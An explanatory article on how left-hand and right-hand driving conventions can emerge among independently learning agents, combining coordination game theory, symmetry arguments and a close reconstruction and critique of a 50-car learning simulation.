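# How left-hand and right-hand traffic conventions emerge among learning agents

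## The problem of two drivers meeting head-on

A side convention is a shared habit of passing oncoming traffic on the same side. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in the United States, and traffic flows in both countries because almost everyone in each keeps to the same side. A law can set this convention, but it can also emerge among learning agents. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts, such as a simulated car, a robot or a pedestrian. Agents that learn separately to avoid collisions can each acquire a habit of steering to one side, and those habits can grow into a left-hand or right-hand rule that nobody designed. Andrejić and Vanchurin gave the clearest statement of this idea in a 2023 simulation of 50 learning cars.

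Even where a law says which side to drive on, it doesn't fully explain why drivers comply. Sugden (1989) pointed out in *Spontaneous Order* that British drivers often ignore the rules on seat belts and windscreen wipers, and that even drunk drivers usually keep left. Fear of prosecution can hardly be why they do so. Studying the problem without the law, the lane markings or the road helps to identify the reason.

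### Four ways to steer

Two cars approach each other head-on across open ground. Each driver has to swerve, and neither knows which way the other will go. Left and right always mean the driver's own left and right, so it matters which way each car is facing. Suppose one car is heading north and the other south. The northbound driver's left is west, and the southbound driver's left is east. There are four possibilities:

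- Both steer left. The northbound car moves west, the southbound car moves east, and they pass.
- Both steer right. The northbound car moves east, the southbound car moves west, and they pass.
- The northbound car steers left and the southbound car steers right. Both move west and they are still on a collision course.
- The northbound car steers right and the southbound car steers left. Both move east, with the same result.

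Two cars meeting head-on pass each other when both drivers make the same choice, left or right, from their own seats. Seen from above, the cars move to opposite sides. A meeting is matched when the drivers make the same choice and mismatched when one picks left and the other picks right.

Now give each driver 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. In each cell the northbound driver's payoff comes first.

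| | Southbound steers left | Southbound steers right |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound steers left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Northbound steers right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which the players do best by choosing the same option and more than one option works. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper, uses the same table as its basic example and applies it to driving. The 0 can stand for a crash or an awkward stop, because the argument depends only on a mismatch being worse than a match and the two kinds of match being equally good.

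An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Both drivers steering left is an equilibrium, since a driver who switches to the right lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Both steering right is one for the same reason. Game theorists call these two equilibria pure because each driver makes a definite choice.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. Suppose the oncoming driver steers left with probability q. Then steering left earns q on average and steering right earns 1 − q. These are equal only when q = 1/2, so if both drivers toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing the odds. This equilibrium is a poor one because half of all meetings fail. Collins (2013) sets out the same three equilibria in *Spontaneous order*, in a discussion of Sugden's essay.

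The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. If drivers in a large population meet at random and a share x of them steer left, steering left earns x and steering right earns 1 − x, a difference of 2x − 1. When 51% steer left, left earns 0.51 and right earns 0.49, so drivers who gradually adopt whatever has been working will shift left. As x rises, so does the advantage of steering left, from 0.02 at 51% to 0.2 at 60% and 0.8 at 90%. A small majority for the right grows in the same way. In a passage that Collins quotes, Sugden wrote that once clearly more people follow one convention than any other, "a self-reinforcing process is in motion."

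The payoffs show which way this process moves, but not how fast. A driver who has had only a few meetings could easily miss a gap as small as 0.02, or have a run of luck that suggests the opposite. The argument also assumes that drivers respond to what has worked and that any driver may meet any other.

Settling on a side makes it easier for people to pass each other. *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* describes two walkers who each pick a side at random and try again if they fail to pass. If each independently picks right with probability p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², and the average number of attempts is one divided by that. They need two attempts on average when p = 1/2, but only about 1.2 when p = 0.9. For cars, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) argue in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* that a left-hand rule is no better or worse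 than a right-hand rule, but having one of them prevents head-on collisions and lets everyone drive faster. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes the alternative as a world where drivers get out at every meeting to negotiate a side.

### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such rules in a 1969 book. Roughly, a convention is a self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem that some other solution could have solved as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition, which has five conditions. For keeping left they come to this:

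- Everyone keeps left.
- Everyone expects everyone else to keep left.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Provided that all drivers but at most one keep left, everyone prefers that all of them do.
- There is another possible regularity, keeping right, that nobody could follow at the same time, and everyone would prefer universal conformity to it if all drivers but at most one kept right.

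Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The fourth condition requires more than an equilibrium, in which neither driver wants to change their own choice. Here, neither driver wants the other to change either, because if either swerves to the wrong side, both are hurt equally. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary.

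Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for simulated cars, and several philosophers have objected to requiring it even of people. Tyler Burge, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, denied that participants in a convention even need to know that an alternative exists. He described an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. Burge held that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with similar effort. A simulated car that has only ever steered left is in much the same position.

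Researchers who study learning agents generally use a less demanding definition of convention. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. This definition drops the requirement of mutual knowledge but keeps the two features that matter for traffic: nobody gains by deviating alone, and another rule would have worked.

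### A mirror and a half-turn

Neither Lewis's definition of a convention nor the driving problem itself determines which convention a group will adopt. Reflecting the scene in an upright mirror placed along the line between the two cars leaves their speeds and the gap between them the same, but turns every swerve to the left into a swerve to the right. The left-hand rule becomes the right-hand rule, and the payoffs are unchanged. So any argument for the left that uses only the facts of the problem can be reflected into an equally good argument for the right.

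More reasoning will not solve this problem. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general theory of how rational players should choose among equilibria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theory implies that each player should randomise in symmetrical games of this kind. The two drivers would then each toss a coin and fail to coordinate half the time. A simple machine that favours neither side and uses no randomness cannot even choose a side. When it sees an oncoming car dead ahead, it can only do something that looks the same in a mirror, such as braking or driving straight on.

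Something outside the problem itself has to determine which side the drivers take, such as a random nudge, a lopsided steering mechanism or the memory of an earlier meeting. Symmetry breaking is the step by which a system with no built-in preference between left and right acquires one.

Mirror symmetry explains why neither side is favored in advance. Two identical cars can still follow a side rule once they have it, because the scene also has rotational symmetry. If the whole scene is rotated by half a turn about the point midway between the cars, each car lands where the other was, facing the way the other faced. Rotation, unlike reflection, preserves left and right, so if both cars were steering left before the half-turn, both are steering left after it, and the scene looks the same. Each car can therefore follow the instruction "steer to your own left" without knowing which of the two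 it is.

The winding number, a quantity that roboticists use, reflects both symmetries. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, define it as the total angle through which the direction from one agent to the other turns during a meeting, divided by a full turn. When two cars both keep left, each driver sees the other car pass from ahead to behind on the right. The direction therefore turns about half a turn clockwise, which gives a winding number of about −1/2 if anticlockwise counts as positive. Both drivers get the same number, as the half-turn symmetry requires. When both keep right, the number is about +1/2, as the mirror symmetry requires.

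The rule "always steer west" is as simple as "always steer left", but two oncoming cars that both follow it will swerve into each other's path. A northbound driver who has just avoided a crash by going left has also gone west, and cannot tell from that event alone which rule to follow at the next meeting. Sugden has argued, against learning models of convention in general, that players need shared standards for extending past experience before experience can coordinate them. If a car senses and steers relative to its own heading, its designer has already supplied a large part of that standard.

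Under a give-way rule, one car proceeds and the other waits or goes round. Rotating the scene by half a turn changes the outcome, because "northbound goes, southbound waits" becomes "southbound goes, northbound waits". Two identical cars that see the same thing and respond in the same way will both go or both wait, and they fail in either case. *Convention for One* calls this a complementary coordination game because the players need different actions. Giving way works only if something distinguishes the two cars. On Sugden's drive to work, for example, there was a bridge too narrow for two vehicles, and the driver who was closer to it when the two came into view had the right of way.

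Without such a cue, agents that yield to each other can get stuck. In one nine-agent simulation by Nakao and colleagues, agents using a standard collision-avoidance method yielded to each other and then stopped. The researchers also tested a controller that rewards a large winding number of either sign, which makes passing left and passing right equally attractive. In a run with seven agents crossing a circle, five could not settle on a side and hesitated on the spot, and the group took 9.9 time units to finish. With a planner trained to choose the sign, the group took 7.4. These are single illustrative runs in crowded crossings, so the difference in times is not a measurement for two cars, but the stalling is what the symmetry argument predicts.

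Learning agents can also acquire give-way roles, but these require one driver to yield and the other to go, whereas side habits work when both drivers share them. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) group agents on the assumption that any two with the same convention are compatible. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when players must take distinct roles and nothing in the environment assigns them.

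### How the cars learn

A learning agent needs a score for its behaviour. One such score is a loss function, which the learning procedure reduces step by step by adjusting the agent. A car's loss might rise when it falls behind on the way to its destination or when another car comes close. Many researchers instead use a reward, which learning increases, and a loss is in effect a reward with the sign flipped. Pal and colleagues give their simulated drivers +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, with small penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. Such a score has the same mirror symmetry as the payoff table, so it can train a car to swerve but doesn't favour left or right.

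An independent learner adjusts its behaviour from its own experience, without shared weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or a central trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as running an ordinary single-agent algorithm in each agent and treating the other agents as part of the environment. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent has its own network and memory of past events, and updates the network to reduce its loss on samples from that memory.

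Learning is difficult here because the environment now contains other learners. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) discuss this as the moving-target problem in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*: the same action in the same situation can bring a different result later because the others have changed. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to a player who always picks rock, but only until that player adapts. In the driving game, adaptation can also help the players coordinate. A mismatched pair becomes matched if only one driver switches sides, but stays mismatched if both switch at once.

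Self-play is training in which agents learn by interacting with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. Maisonhaute and colleagues distinguish a broad sense, in which all the agents use the same learning algorithm, from a narrow one, in which an agent meets copies of itself. A car that always steers left will always match its own copy, because the copy steers left too. Fifty independent learners with identical algorithms count as self-play only in the broad sense, and they may end up on different sides.

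Success in self-play is also weak evidence that an agent will coordinate with strangers. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that cars trained together in a virtual world might never hit each other and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they later join.

### Habit, pair and population

Three questions about side conventions are easily confused: how one car forms a habit, how the habits of two cars fit together, and how a whole population comes to share a habit.

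Whether a single car steers consistently to one side depends on its own history and memory, and its habit can be perfectly regular without any other car sharing it. *Convention for One* gives the example of Ryan, who keeps chickens in a coop with two doors and always uses the front one in winter so that the snow on that path stays trampled down. The paper argues that this is a convention between Ryan's past and future selves. That may be right, but a side convention in traffic needs other cars, so one car always steering left is not enough to establish it.

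The payoff table covers a single meeting between two cars with fixed habits. The meeting succeeds if both keep left or both keep right, and fails if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Whether a failed meeting then changes their habits depends on how the cars learn.

Neither answer settles the question about populations. Suppose that 25 of 50 cars always steer left and the other 25 always steer right. Each car has a firm habit, but when it meets one of the other 49 at random, the two match only 24 times in 49, slightly less often than if every car chose its side by coin toss. *Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics* (2016) shows the difference between habit and convention with a mathematical model of a crowd in which each pedestrian has a preferred side for passing. The crowd develops a norm of passing on the left or on the right if the pedestrians are attentive enough to each other's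 preferences; otherwise, they keep their individual preferences and no norm appears.

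## A simulation in which cars learn while they drive

The idea that a car's first avoided collision can lead it to favor one side comes from a simulation that Andrejić and Vanchurin described in *Autonomous particles* (2023). They wanted to know how little information a driver needs, and the left-hand and right-hand rules emerged incidentally. The paper explains those rules in only a few sentences, so anyone assessing the explanation has to look closely at the model's design.

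The electric and magnetic fields at an electron's position determine how it moves, however many other charges produce those fields. Andrejić and Vanchurin argued that a car could likewise reduce everything around it to a few numbers. They chose these numbers by symmetry, whereas engineers usually give a neural network the raw data and train it to pick out what matters. Each number, which they called an invariant, had to stay the same if the whole scene shifted or rotated, or if two of the other cars swapped places.

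### Fifty cars on an open plane

The simulation has 50 cars on a flat square with no roads or lanes. Each car starts at rest with a random position, orientation and destination. When a car arrives, it gets another random destination, so the cars keep crossing each other's paths.

Andrejić and Vanchurin drew each car as a rectangle of 260 by 140 units. The speed limit is 1 unit per time step, so a car needs at least 260 steps to travel its own length. Because every car updates its network at every step, a single meeting between two cars can span hundreds of updates.

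The cars are very simple. They have no reverse gear or brakes, and they can turn as sharply as the network's output requires. But each car's sensors detect the exact relative position and velocity of the other 49.

Each of the 50 cars learns independently with its own network. The networks all have the same design and the same kind of loss function, but the cars send each other no messages, so any convention about which side to drive on has to come from their encounters.

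### Four numbers in, one velocity out

Each car turns what it detects into four inputs:

- a measure of how close the other cars are;
- a measure of how fast nearby cars are closing in;
- the rate at which the car is moving away from its destination, which is negative when it is getting closer;
- its own speed.

Training doesn't change the formulas that produce these four inputs. The inputs feed 24 neurons that also connect to one another, and two output neurons set the velocity. Each of these 26 neurons receives signals from the 24 neurons and the four inputs, which makes 26 × 28 = 728 weights. Each also has a bias, a trainable constant that it adds to its incoming signals. That brings the total to 754 trainable variables per car, which is tiny for a neural network.

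The outputs give the car's new velocity relative to its current heading. Neither the inputs nor the outputs contain a compass direction, so any habit a car forms has to be relative to its own heading.

The inputs don't distinguish left from right either. An oncoming car or a destination slightly to the left produces the same four numbers as one equally far to the right. If the weights never changed, a car would have to make the same turn in both cases. Information about sides enters through the weight updates, which use the actual positions and velocities. Steering therefore depends partly on the cars continuing to learn as they drive.

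A last formula converts the two output signals, w₁ and w₂, into a velocity:

v = σ(|z|) × z/|z|, where z = (tanh(w₁/5), tanh(w₂/5))

Here z/|z| sets the direction and σ(|z|) sets the speed. Andrejić and Vanchurin describe σ as the usual sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1, and use it to enforce the speed limit. But |z| runs from 0 to √2, so the standard sigmoid would only give values from 0.5 to about 0.80. After its first move, a car could then never travel slower than half the speed limit, so it couldn't stop to let another car pass. Anyone rebuilding the simulation would need to know whether the original program used exactly this function.

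### One time step

Each step has the same order for every car:

1. The car detects the positions and velocities of the others and computes its four inputs.
2. The network makes a first forward pass, meaning that it turns the inputs into a proposed velocity. The car doesn't move yet.
3. The program works out the loss that the proposal would produce and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce it.
4. The network makes a second forward pass with the same inputs and the new weights. This output sets the car's actual velocity, and the car moves.

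The new position is the old position plus the average of the old and new velocities. The cycle then begins again.

The adjustment in the third part of the cycle is gradient descent. For each trainable variable Q, the program calculates how much the loss H would change if Q changed slightly, and then moves Q in the opposite direction:

change in Q = −0.5 × ∂H/∂Q

Andrejić and Vanchurin kept the learning rate fixed at 0.5 throughout. The cars therefore never stop learning, and an update late in the run can change a network as much as an early one.

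Each update also covers only the next step. At each step, a car changes its velocity in whatever way reduces the loss one step ahead, without planning a route around an oncoming vehicle. Unlike many reinforcement learning systems, the cars don't train on stored past events or on a sum of future rewards.

### The loss function

The loss has three parts:

H = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂

The first part, φ₀, draws the car toward its destination:

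φ₀ = u · n + 1/√(1 − |u|²)

Here u is the car's new velocity and n is a unit vector pointing from the destination to the car. The product u · n is the speed at which the car moves away from its destination. It is lowest when the car heads straight there, and it doesn't weaken with distance, so a distant car has as much incentive to head there as a nearby one.

The square-root term discourages driving close to the speed limit. Andrejić and Vanchurin added it because cars near the limit behaved unstably. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so training mostly changed their direction and had little effect on their speed. With this term, a lone car heading for its destination has the lowest loss at a speed of about 0.56.

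The second part penalises closeness:

φ₁ = 10⁶ × the sum of 1/d³ over all other cars

where d is the distance to each. Halving the distance multiplies the penalty by eight. A single car 200 units away adds 0.125 to the loss, one at 100 units adds 1, and one at 50 units adds 8.

The third part penalises approaching another car, especially when it is already near. If c is the speed at which the gap to another car is shrinking, then

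φ₂ = 10⁶ × the sum of c/d³ over all other cars

Two cars approaching head-on have a large positive c. Once they have passed and are moving apart, c is negative and the term lowers the loss.

For steering, φ₂ matters much more than φ₁. A car moves at most 1 unit per step, so it can barely change a gap of 100 units before the next update, but it can change its closing speed immediately. At 100 units, φ₂ affects the choice of velocity as strongly as the destination does, and more than 60 times as strongly as φ₁ does. At 200 units, its effect is only an eighth as strong as the destination's. This is why the cars drive straight when alone and react when they meet.

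The multiplier of 10⁶ in effect sets the size of the cars, and Andrejić and Vanchurin chose it by trial and error to match the rectangles on the screen. The match can only be rough, because the loss depends only on the distance between two cars' centres, as if each car were a circle. When two cars touch nose to nose, their centres are 260 units apart and φ₁ is about 0.06, but when they touch side by side, their centres are 140 units apart and φ₁ is about 0.36.

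Like the scores in the previous section, this loss favours neither side.

### Guessing the next move

The loss depends on the situation at the end of the step, but each car chooses its velocity at the start, at the same time as the other 49 and without access to their networks. It therefore cannot determine in advance what they will do.

Andrejić and Vanchurin had each car assume that the others would keep their current velocities, and estimate their new positions by adding one step of travel at those velocities to their current positions. Andrejić and Vanchurin also suggested giving each car a second network trained to predict the others' movements, but they didn't use one in the simulation.

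This guess is accurate over one step, because even if another car reversed direction completely, its position would differ from the estimate by at most 1 unit, and a car is 260 units long. The guess is poor over a whole meeting, since each driver expects the other to carry straight on when both are about to swerve. Neither driver tries to anticipate which side the other will take, so if their habits match, it isn't because they predicted each other.

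### What the cars did

Andrejić and Vanchurin report that every car always reached its destination, and that cars far from any traffic drove straight there. When two cars met, each steered to one side and slowed slightly. The side a car took depended on its first experience of avoiding a collision, and it tried to steer to the same side in later close encounters. Some cars learned a left-hand rule, and others could learn a right-hand rule. Cars with the same rule passed each other much more efficiently.

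When three or more cars met, they formed something like a roundabout. In the illustrated example, three cars go around one another until the congestion clears. The plane contains no roundabout, and no term in the loss refers to one.

They track only one quantity over time, the loss averaged over all 50 cars. At first it falls exponentially with a characteristic time of about 100 steps, so the excess over its eventual level shrinks to about 37% of its initial size after 100 steps and 5% after 300. It then fluctuates, with no obvious change in the size of the swings. They conclude that the cars learn the basics of driving, reaching destinations and avoiding collisions, within the first 1,000 steps.

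The curve is better evidence for the first of those skills than for the second. A car can travel at most 100 units in 100 steps, less than its own width, and less than four car lengths in 1,000 steps, so some cars could easily get through this period without meeting another head-on. Much of the early fall in loss could come from cars turning toward their destinations and from badly placed neighbours moving apart. For example, if the random starting positions put one pair 20 units apart, that pair would add 5 to the average loss of the 50 cars, while a lone car cruising at its preferred speed has a loss of only about 0.65.

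Andrejić and Vanchurin also state that cars can quickly relearn their behaviour when necessary, including switching between right-hand and left-hand rules. They attribute this entirely to the small number of inputs and neurons. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't train a larger network for comparison, and the high fixed learning rate could also explain it.

### How many cars kept left?

Andrejić and Vanchurin don't report how many of the 50 cars kept left and how many kept right, or whether that split changed during the run. Their examples show only that at least one meeting was matched and at least one was mismatched. The simulation is therefore evidence that individual cars can form habits, but not that those habits grew into a convention.

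The average loss cannot show whether the cars settled on one side of the road, or which side they chose. A population that all kept left would have the same average loss as one that all kept right. If the cars had slowly converged on one side, and matched meetings were much more efficient, the average loss might have drifted down as mismatched meetings became rarer. There is no obvious drift after the initial fall. The cars may have settled on a side very early or not at all, or meetings may have been too small a part of the total loss for the difference to show.

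They also give no measurement to support the claim that matched meetings are more efficient. Their evidence is selected encounters and an animation, and they don't report the average delay for either kind of meeting. They describe the cars as driving without colliding but don't report a count of collisions.

Other omissions make the result hard to reproduce. Andrejić and Vanchurin don't give the size of the square, so readers can't work out how crowded it was or how often cars met. They describe only one run of the simulation, so it's unclear whether the population would divide the same way again.

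They also don't explain how they set the starting weights, which matters for the claim about first encounters. If all 50 networks began with the same weights, the cars might have shared a slight lean to one side before any of them met. If each network began with different random weights, a car's lean might have come from those weights, and its first meeting might only have revealed it.

Reconciling the two claims about habits also requires numbers. A car is supposed to keep the side it took in its first encounter, but also to be able to switch quickly. Both can be true if cars switch only in unusual circumstances. But Andrejić and Vanchurin don't report what makes a car switch or how often any of them did, and the consequences of a habit are very different depending on whether it lasts for two encounters or two hundred.

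### Later work

Vanchurin has returned to the underlying idea, but not to the traffic simulation. *Emergent field theories from neural networks* (Vanchurin, 2024) derives equations of particle physics from the dynamics of neural networks. It cites the car simulation as showing that physical symmetries significantly improve the behaviour of autonomous vehicles, which is a stronger claim than the original result supports. The 2023 simulation showed that cars could drive using only invariants, but it didn't include cars that drove without them, so it couldn't measure an improvement.

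*Molecular Learning Dynamics* (Gusev and Vanchurin, 2025) applies a similar scheme to water. Each atom is an agent that detects the others, summarises their distances in a few invariants and moves to reduce a loss. Gusev and Vanchurin fitted the loss functions to data from a conventional physics simulation of 128 water molecules. Their version then ran 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, compared with about 10 hours for the conventional one. This supports the use of invariants as a compact description of an agent's surroundings. It isn't evidence about side conventions, because the atoms follow fixed loss functions and don't form individual habits from their encounters.

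An independent group has published the kind of count missing for the cars, though for a different choice. In *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter*, Bektas, Alsina and Rulands (2025) placed 200 particles on a ring of discrete sites and gave each its own learning system. A particle could hop one site in either direction. It received +1 for landing on an empty site and −100 for landing on an occupied one, and trained only on its own history.

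When particles filled fewer than about three in ten sites, they all ended up travelling the same way round the ring, in a direction that varied from run to run. At higher densities they formed two groups moving in opposite directions. The groups were nearly equal in size, more so than if each particle's direction had been set by an independent coin toss. This division lowered the particles' average reward, which rose at first and then fell at about the time the two groups formed.

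Bektas and colleagues attribute the split to how the particles value future rewards. A particle does better when its collisions are spread out over time, so it benefits from spending less time beside the same neighbour, and moving in the opposite direction to that neighbour shortens their time together. A simpler model they built from this effect and ordinary repulsion also switched from one shared direction to two opposed groups as density rose.

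These particles moved on a one-dimensional ring, so they could not steer around each other and chose only a direction of travel, not a side on which to pass. The experiment shows that separate learners with the same penalty for collisions can all choose the same direction at one density and split almost evenly at another. It doesn't show what the 50 cars did, but their behavior could also depend heavily on density, and therefore on the unreported size of the square.

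## How the first avoided collision can fix a car's side

Each of the 50 cars first had to acquire a habit. Andrejić and Vanchurin report that a car keeps to the side it took when it first avoided a collision, but they don't derive this from their equations. The explanation below is a reconstruction from the published formulas, not one they wrote or tested against their program.

### One set of weights holds one side

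A car's four inputs are the same in a scene and its mirror image because their formulas use only lengths and dot products. (A dot product combines two vectors into one number, which is positive when they point roughly the same way and negative when roughly opposite.) *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) defines rotations and reflections together as the transformations that preserve dot products, so reflecting a scene doesn't change any number computed from them.

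With fixed weights, a car's turn can therefore vary with distance and speed, but not with which side the oncoming car is on. If it turns 10° to the right, it moves away from an oncoming car on its left but towards one on its right.

Andrejić and Vanchurin chose the smallest set of inputs from which they could express the loss. That is sensible for calculating a loss, which stays the same when the scene is mirrored, but the best turn switches sides. Lippmann and Hamprecht make the same distinction for molecules, where reflecting a molecule leaves its energy unchanged but reflects the forces on its atoms.

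A controller can still turn the correct way using numbers that ignore left and right if it multiplies them by vectors. *Scalars are universal* (2021) proves that any rule whose output rotates and reflects with the scene can be written as a sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by a number that is the same in the mirror image. One such rule is "move away from the other car, more strongly when it is close," which steers left or right depending on where the other car is. The network in the car simulation instead outputs one number for forward motion and one for sideways motion, without multiplying either by a vector pointing to the other car. The sideways axis always points to the same side of the car.

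The theorem also covers a car dead ahead. If a rule only has to be symmetric under rotations, its output can include a direction that no combination of the input vectors provides, but only when those vectors span one dimension fewer than the space. On a flat plane, that means they all lie along one line, as they do when the other car and the destination are both straight ahead. A mirror-symmetric rule can then only speed up, slow down or reverse, while a rule with only rotational symmetry can also turn, always to the same side.

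### Which way the loss pushes

With fixed weights ruled out, the only thing that can tell a car which side another car is on is the gradient of the loss, which the program computes just before each move. For the approach penalty φ₂, the gradient with respect to the car's new velocity is

10⁶ × r/d⁴

where r is the arrow from the car to the other one and d is its length. Suppose an oncoming car is 200 units ahead and 20 to the left. Then d² = 200² + 20² = 40,400 and d⁴ is about 1.63 × 10⁹. The gradient is about 0.12 along the road and 0.012 to the left. Moving forward or left would raise the loss, so gradient descent slows the car and pushes it right.

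| Position of the oncoming car | Gradient along the road | Sideways gradient | Sideways push on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ahead, 20 to the left | 0.12 | 0.012 to the left | to the right |
| 200 ahead, no offset | 0.125 | 0 | none |
| 200 ahead, 20 to the right | 0.12 | 0.012 to the right | to the left |

Reversing the offset reverses the sideways gradient without changing its size. The gradient is zero with no offset and about 0.0006 with an offset of 1 unit, so a tiny difference decides which way the car moves. The gradient then grows as the gap shrinks and as moving right puts the other car further to the left. Even with the offset still at 20, the gradient is 0.18 at 100 units, about 15 times what it was at 200. If the car's destination is straight ahead, the velocity with the lowest loss points less than 1° away from it at 200 units and roughly 70° away at 100.

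At a distance of 200 units, the position terms in the loss add only about 2% to the sideways push. The 260-unit rectangles on the screen would already overlap at that distance, so these numbers illustrate the equations rather than a moment in the published pictures.

The tiny difference can also come from the car's destination. A destination 1° to the left of the car's heading pulls it left with a strength of 0.017, more than the other car's push of 0.012. If the offset stays at 20, the other car's push becomes stronger by the time the gap is 180 units, but the car may have begun to turn by then. A car's "first experience" of avoiding a collision therefore depends partly on the direction of its destination.

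Two cars that meet head-on with no prior lean should also swerve to the same side, because the half-turn symmetry means each has the other on the same side. If each has the other on its left, the gradient pushes both to their own right, and they pass and leave with the same lean. Another pair elsewhere on the plane could just as easily leave with the opposite lean.

### What the updates leave behind

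The gradient applies to a single step, but the update that it causes stays in the weights. Take a weight that carries one of the inputs directly to the output neuron for sideways motion. One update changes it by

−0.5 × g × s × φ

where g is the sideways gradient, s is how strongly that neuron moves the car sideways, and φ is the size of the input. In a mirrored scene only g changes, and it changes sign. For a car with no prior lean, an oncoming car on the left and one on the right therefore alter the weight by equal amounts in opposite directions.

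A car's habit of turning to one side can last because of the factor φ. The closeness input φ₁ is about 0.9 when another car is 100 units ahead with an offset of 20, about 0.12 at 200 units, and 0.001 at 1,000. The weight on this input therefore changes mainly when the cars are closest, and one update at 100 units changes it more than 100 times as much as one at 200. After the meeting, φ₁ falls almost to zero, so the weight hardly changes or affects the steering. At the next close meeting, φ₁ rises and the stored weight turns the car to the same side as before, whichever side the other car is on.

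Some of the lean goes into the neuron's bias, which acts all the time and makes the car drift off course when it is alone. The drift raises the destination part of the loss, so updates on the open road remove this part of the lean. Those updates could also weaken the rest, because some of the 24 inner neurons may be active both in traffic and on the open road. Finding out how much of the lean remains would require running the program.

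### Starting weights could do the same

The process that preserves a habit between meetings would also preserve a bias in the random starting weights. If the starting weight on φ₁ happens to push a car to the right, driving alone would barely correct it, because φ₁ is then close to zero. The car would first noticeably move right at its first close meeting, so it would look as if it had learned to do so there.

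Even a small starting weight could influence which side the car takes. If σ is the standard sigmoid and the car is cruising at its preferred speed of 0.56, s is about 0.46. With an offset of 20, one update at a distance of 200 units then changes the weight on φ₁ by about 0.00035, so nearly 300 such updates would be needed to cancel a starting weight of 0.1. At 100 units, each update changes the weight by about 0.04, so three would be enough. The starting weights therefore matter more early in the approach, and the updates matter more near the end, but by then the car may already have gone to one side.

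A network can favor one output before any training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that an untrained classifier's structure can make it put every example in the same class, even without explicit biases. The activation function, network depth and data preparation all influence this effect. The sign of a car's sideways output also picks one of two options, as a two-class classifier does, and random weights will rarely make that output exactly zero.

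Andrejić and Vanchurin had no control that separates the two explanations. Their observation that each car's first swerve predicts its later ones fits both.

### A test with mirrored first meetings

The two explanations predict different results if cars with identical starting weights have mirrored first meetings. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable method. It copied a network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data and noise. Changing a single weight made the two copies diverge when the change came early in training, but not when it came later.

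That result makes it plausible that one early meeting could matter, but doesn't show that one does. Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks by their weights, internal activity and loss, and didn't measure anything like a preferred side. They also found that training became more stable when the learning rate started low and rose gradually, whereas the cars' learning rate stays at 0.5 throughout.

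For the cars, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Copy one set of starting weights into two cars.
2. Send each car towards a destination straight ahead, and have it meet a scripted car that drives in a straight line. The scripted car is 20 units to the left for one copy and 20 to the right for the other.
3. Switch off learning and place an oncoming car dead ahead of each copy. That scene is its own mirror image, so any turn must come from the stored weights.
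4. Switch learning back on, give both copies the same further traffic, and repeat the dead-ahead check after each meeting.

In the third step, the two copies will turn opposite ways if the first meeting fixes the side, and the same way if the starting weights fix it. The fourth step measures how long the habit lasts, which the original simulation did not establish. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller offsets would probably show both effects, with the starting weights determining the side when the other car is almost directly ahead and the first meeting determining it otherwise.

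The network can also start completely neutral. All sideways motion passes through one output neuron, which has 28 incoming weights and a bias. If those 29 of the network's 754 numbers are set to zero, the car doesn't turn until it learns to. It can still learn, because the updates to those weights depend on the signals arriving at the neuron, not on the weights' current values. Two neutral copies with mirrored first meetings must behave as exact mirror images, apart from rounding errors. If they don't, the program has a fault or a hidden asymmetry that favors one side.

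Research on other networks shows that a single set of starting weights wouldn't be enough. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) paired every starting seed with every ordering of the training data, and found that seed and ordering caused similar amounts of variation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found them about equally influential on unfamiliar data. But neither affected accuracy on the kind of data the models had trained on, much as a car's preferred side needn't affect its average loss.

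The two sources can also interact. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, found that the same starting weights could produce one of the three best results with one combination of data order and training noise, and one of the three worst with another. A researcher who tried only one starting network for the cars might get a clear result that did not hold for another.

### How a habit can reverse

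Some simulations store each driver's habit as a separate number. These cars have only their weights, which don't record which meeting came first. Since the learning rate never falls, the first meeting has a lasting advantage only because it leaves the cars with a bias toward one side, which they bring to each later meeting.

Suppose a car with a habit of swerving right meets a car 20 units to its right. Its stored weights turn it right, across the other car's path, while the gradient pushes it left. If it gets across before the updates cancel its habit, the other car is then on its left, so the gradient reverses and strengthens the habit of swerving right. If it doesn't get across in time, the large updates at close range push it left and may leave it with a habit of swerving left.

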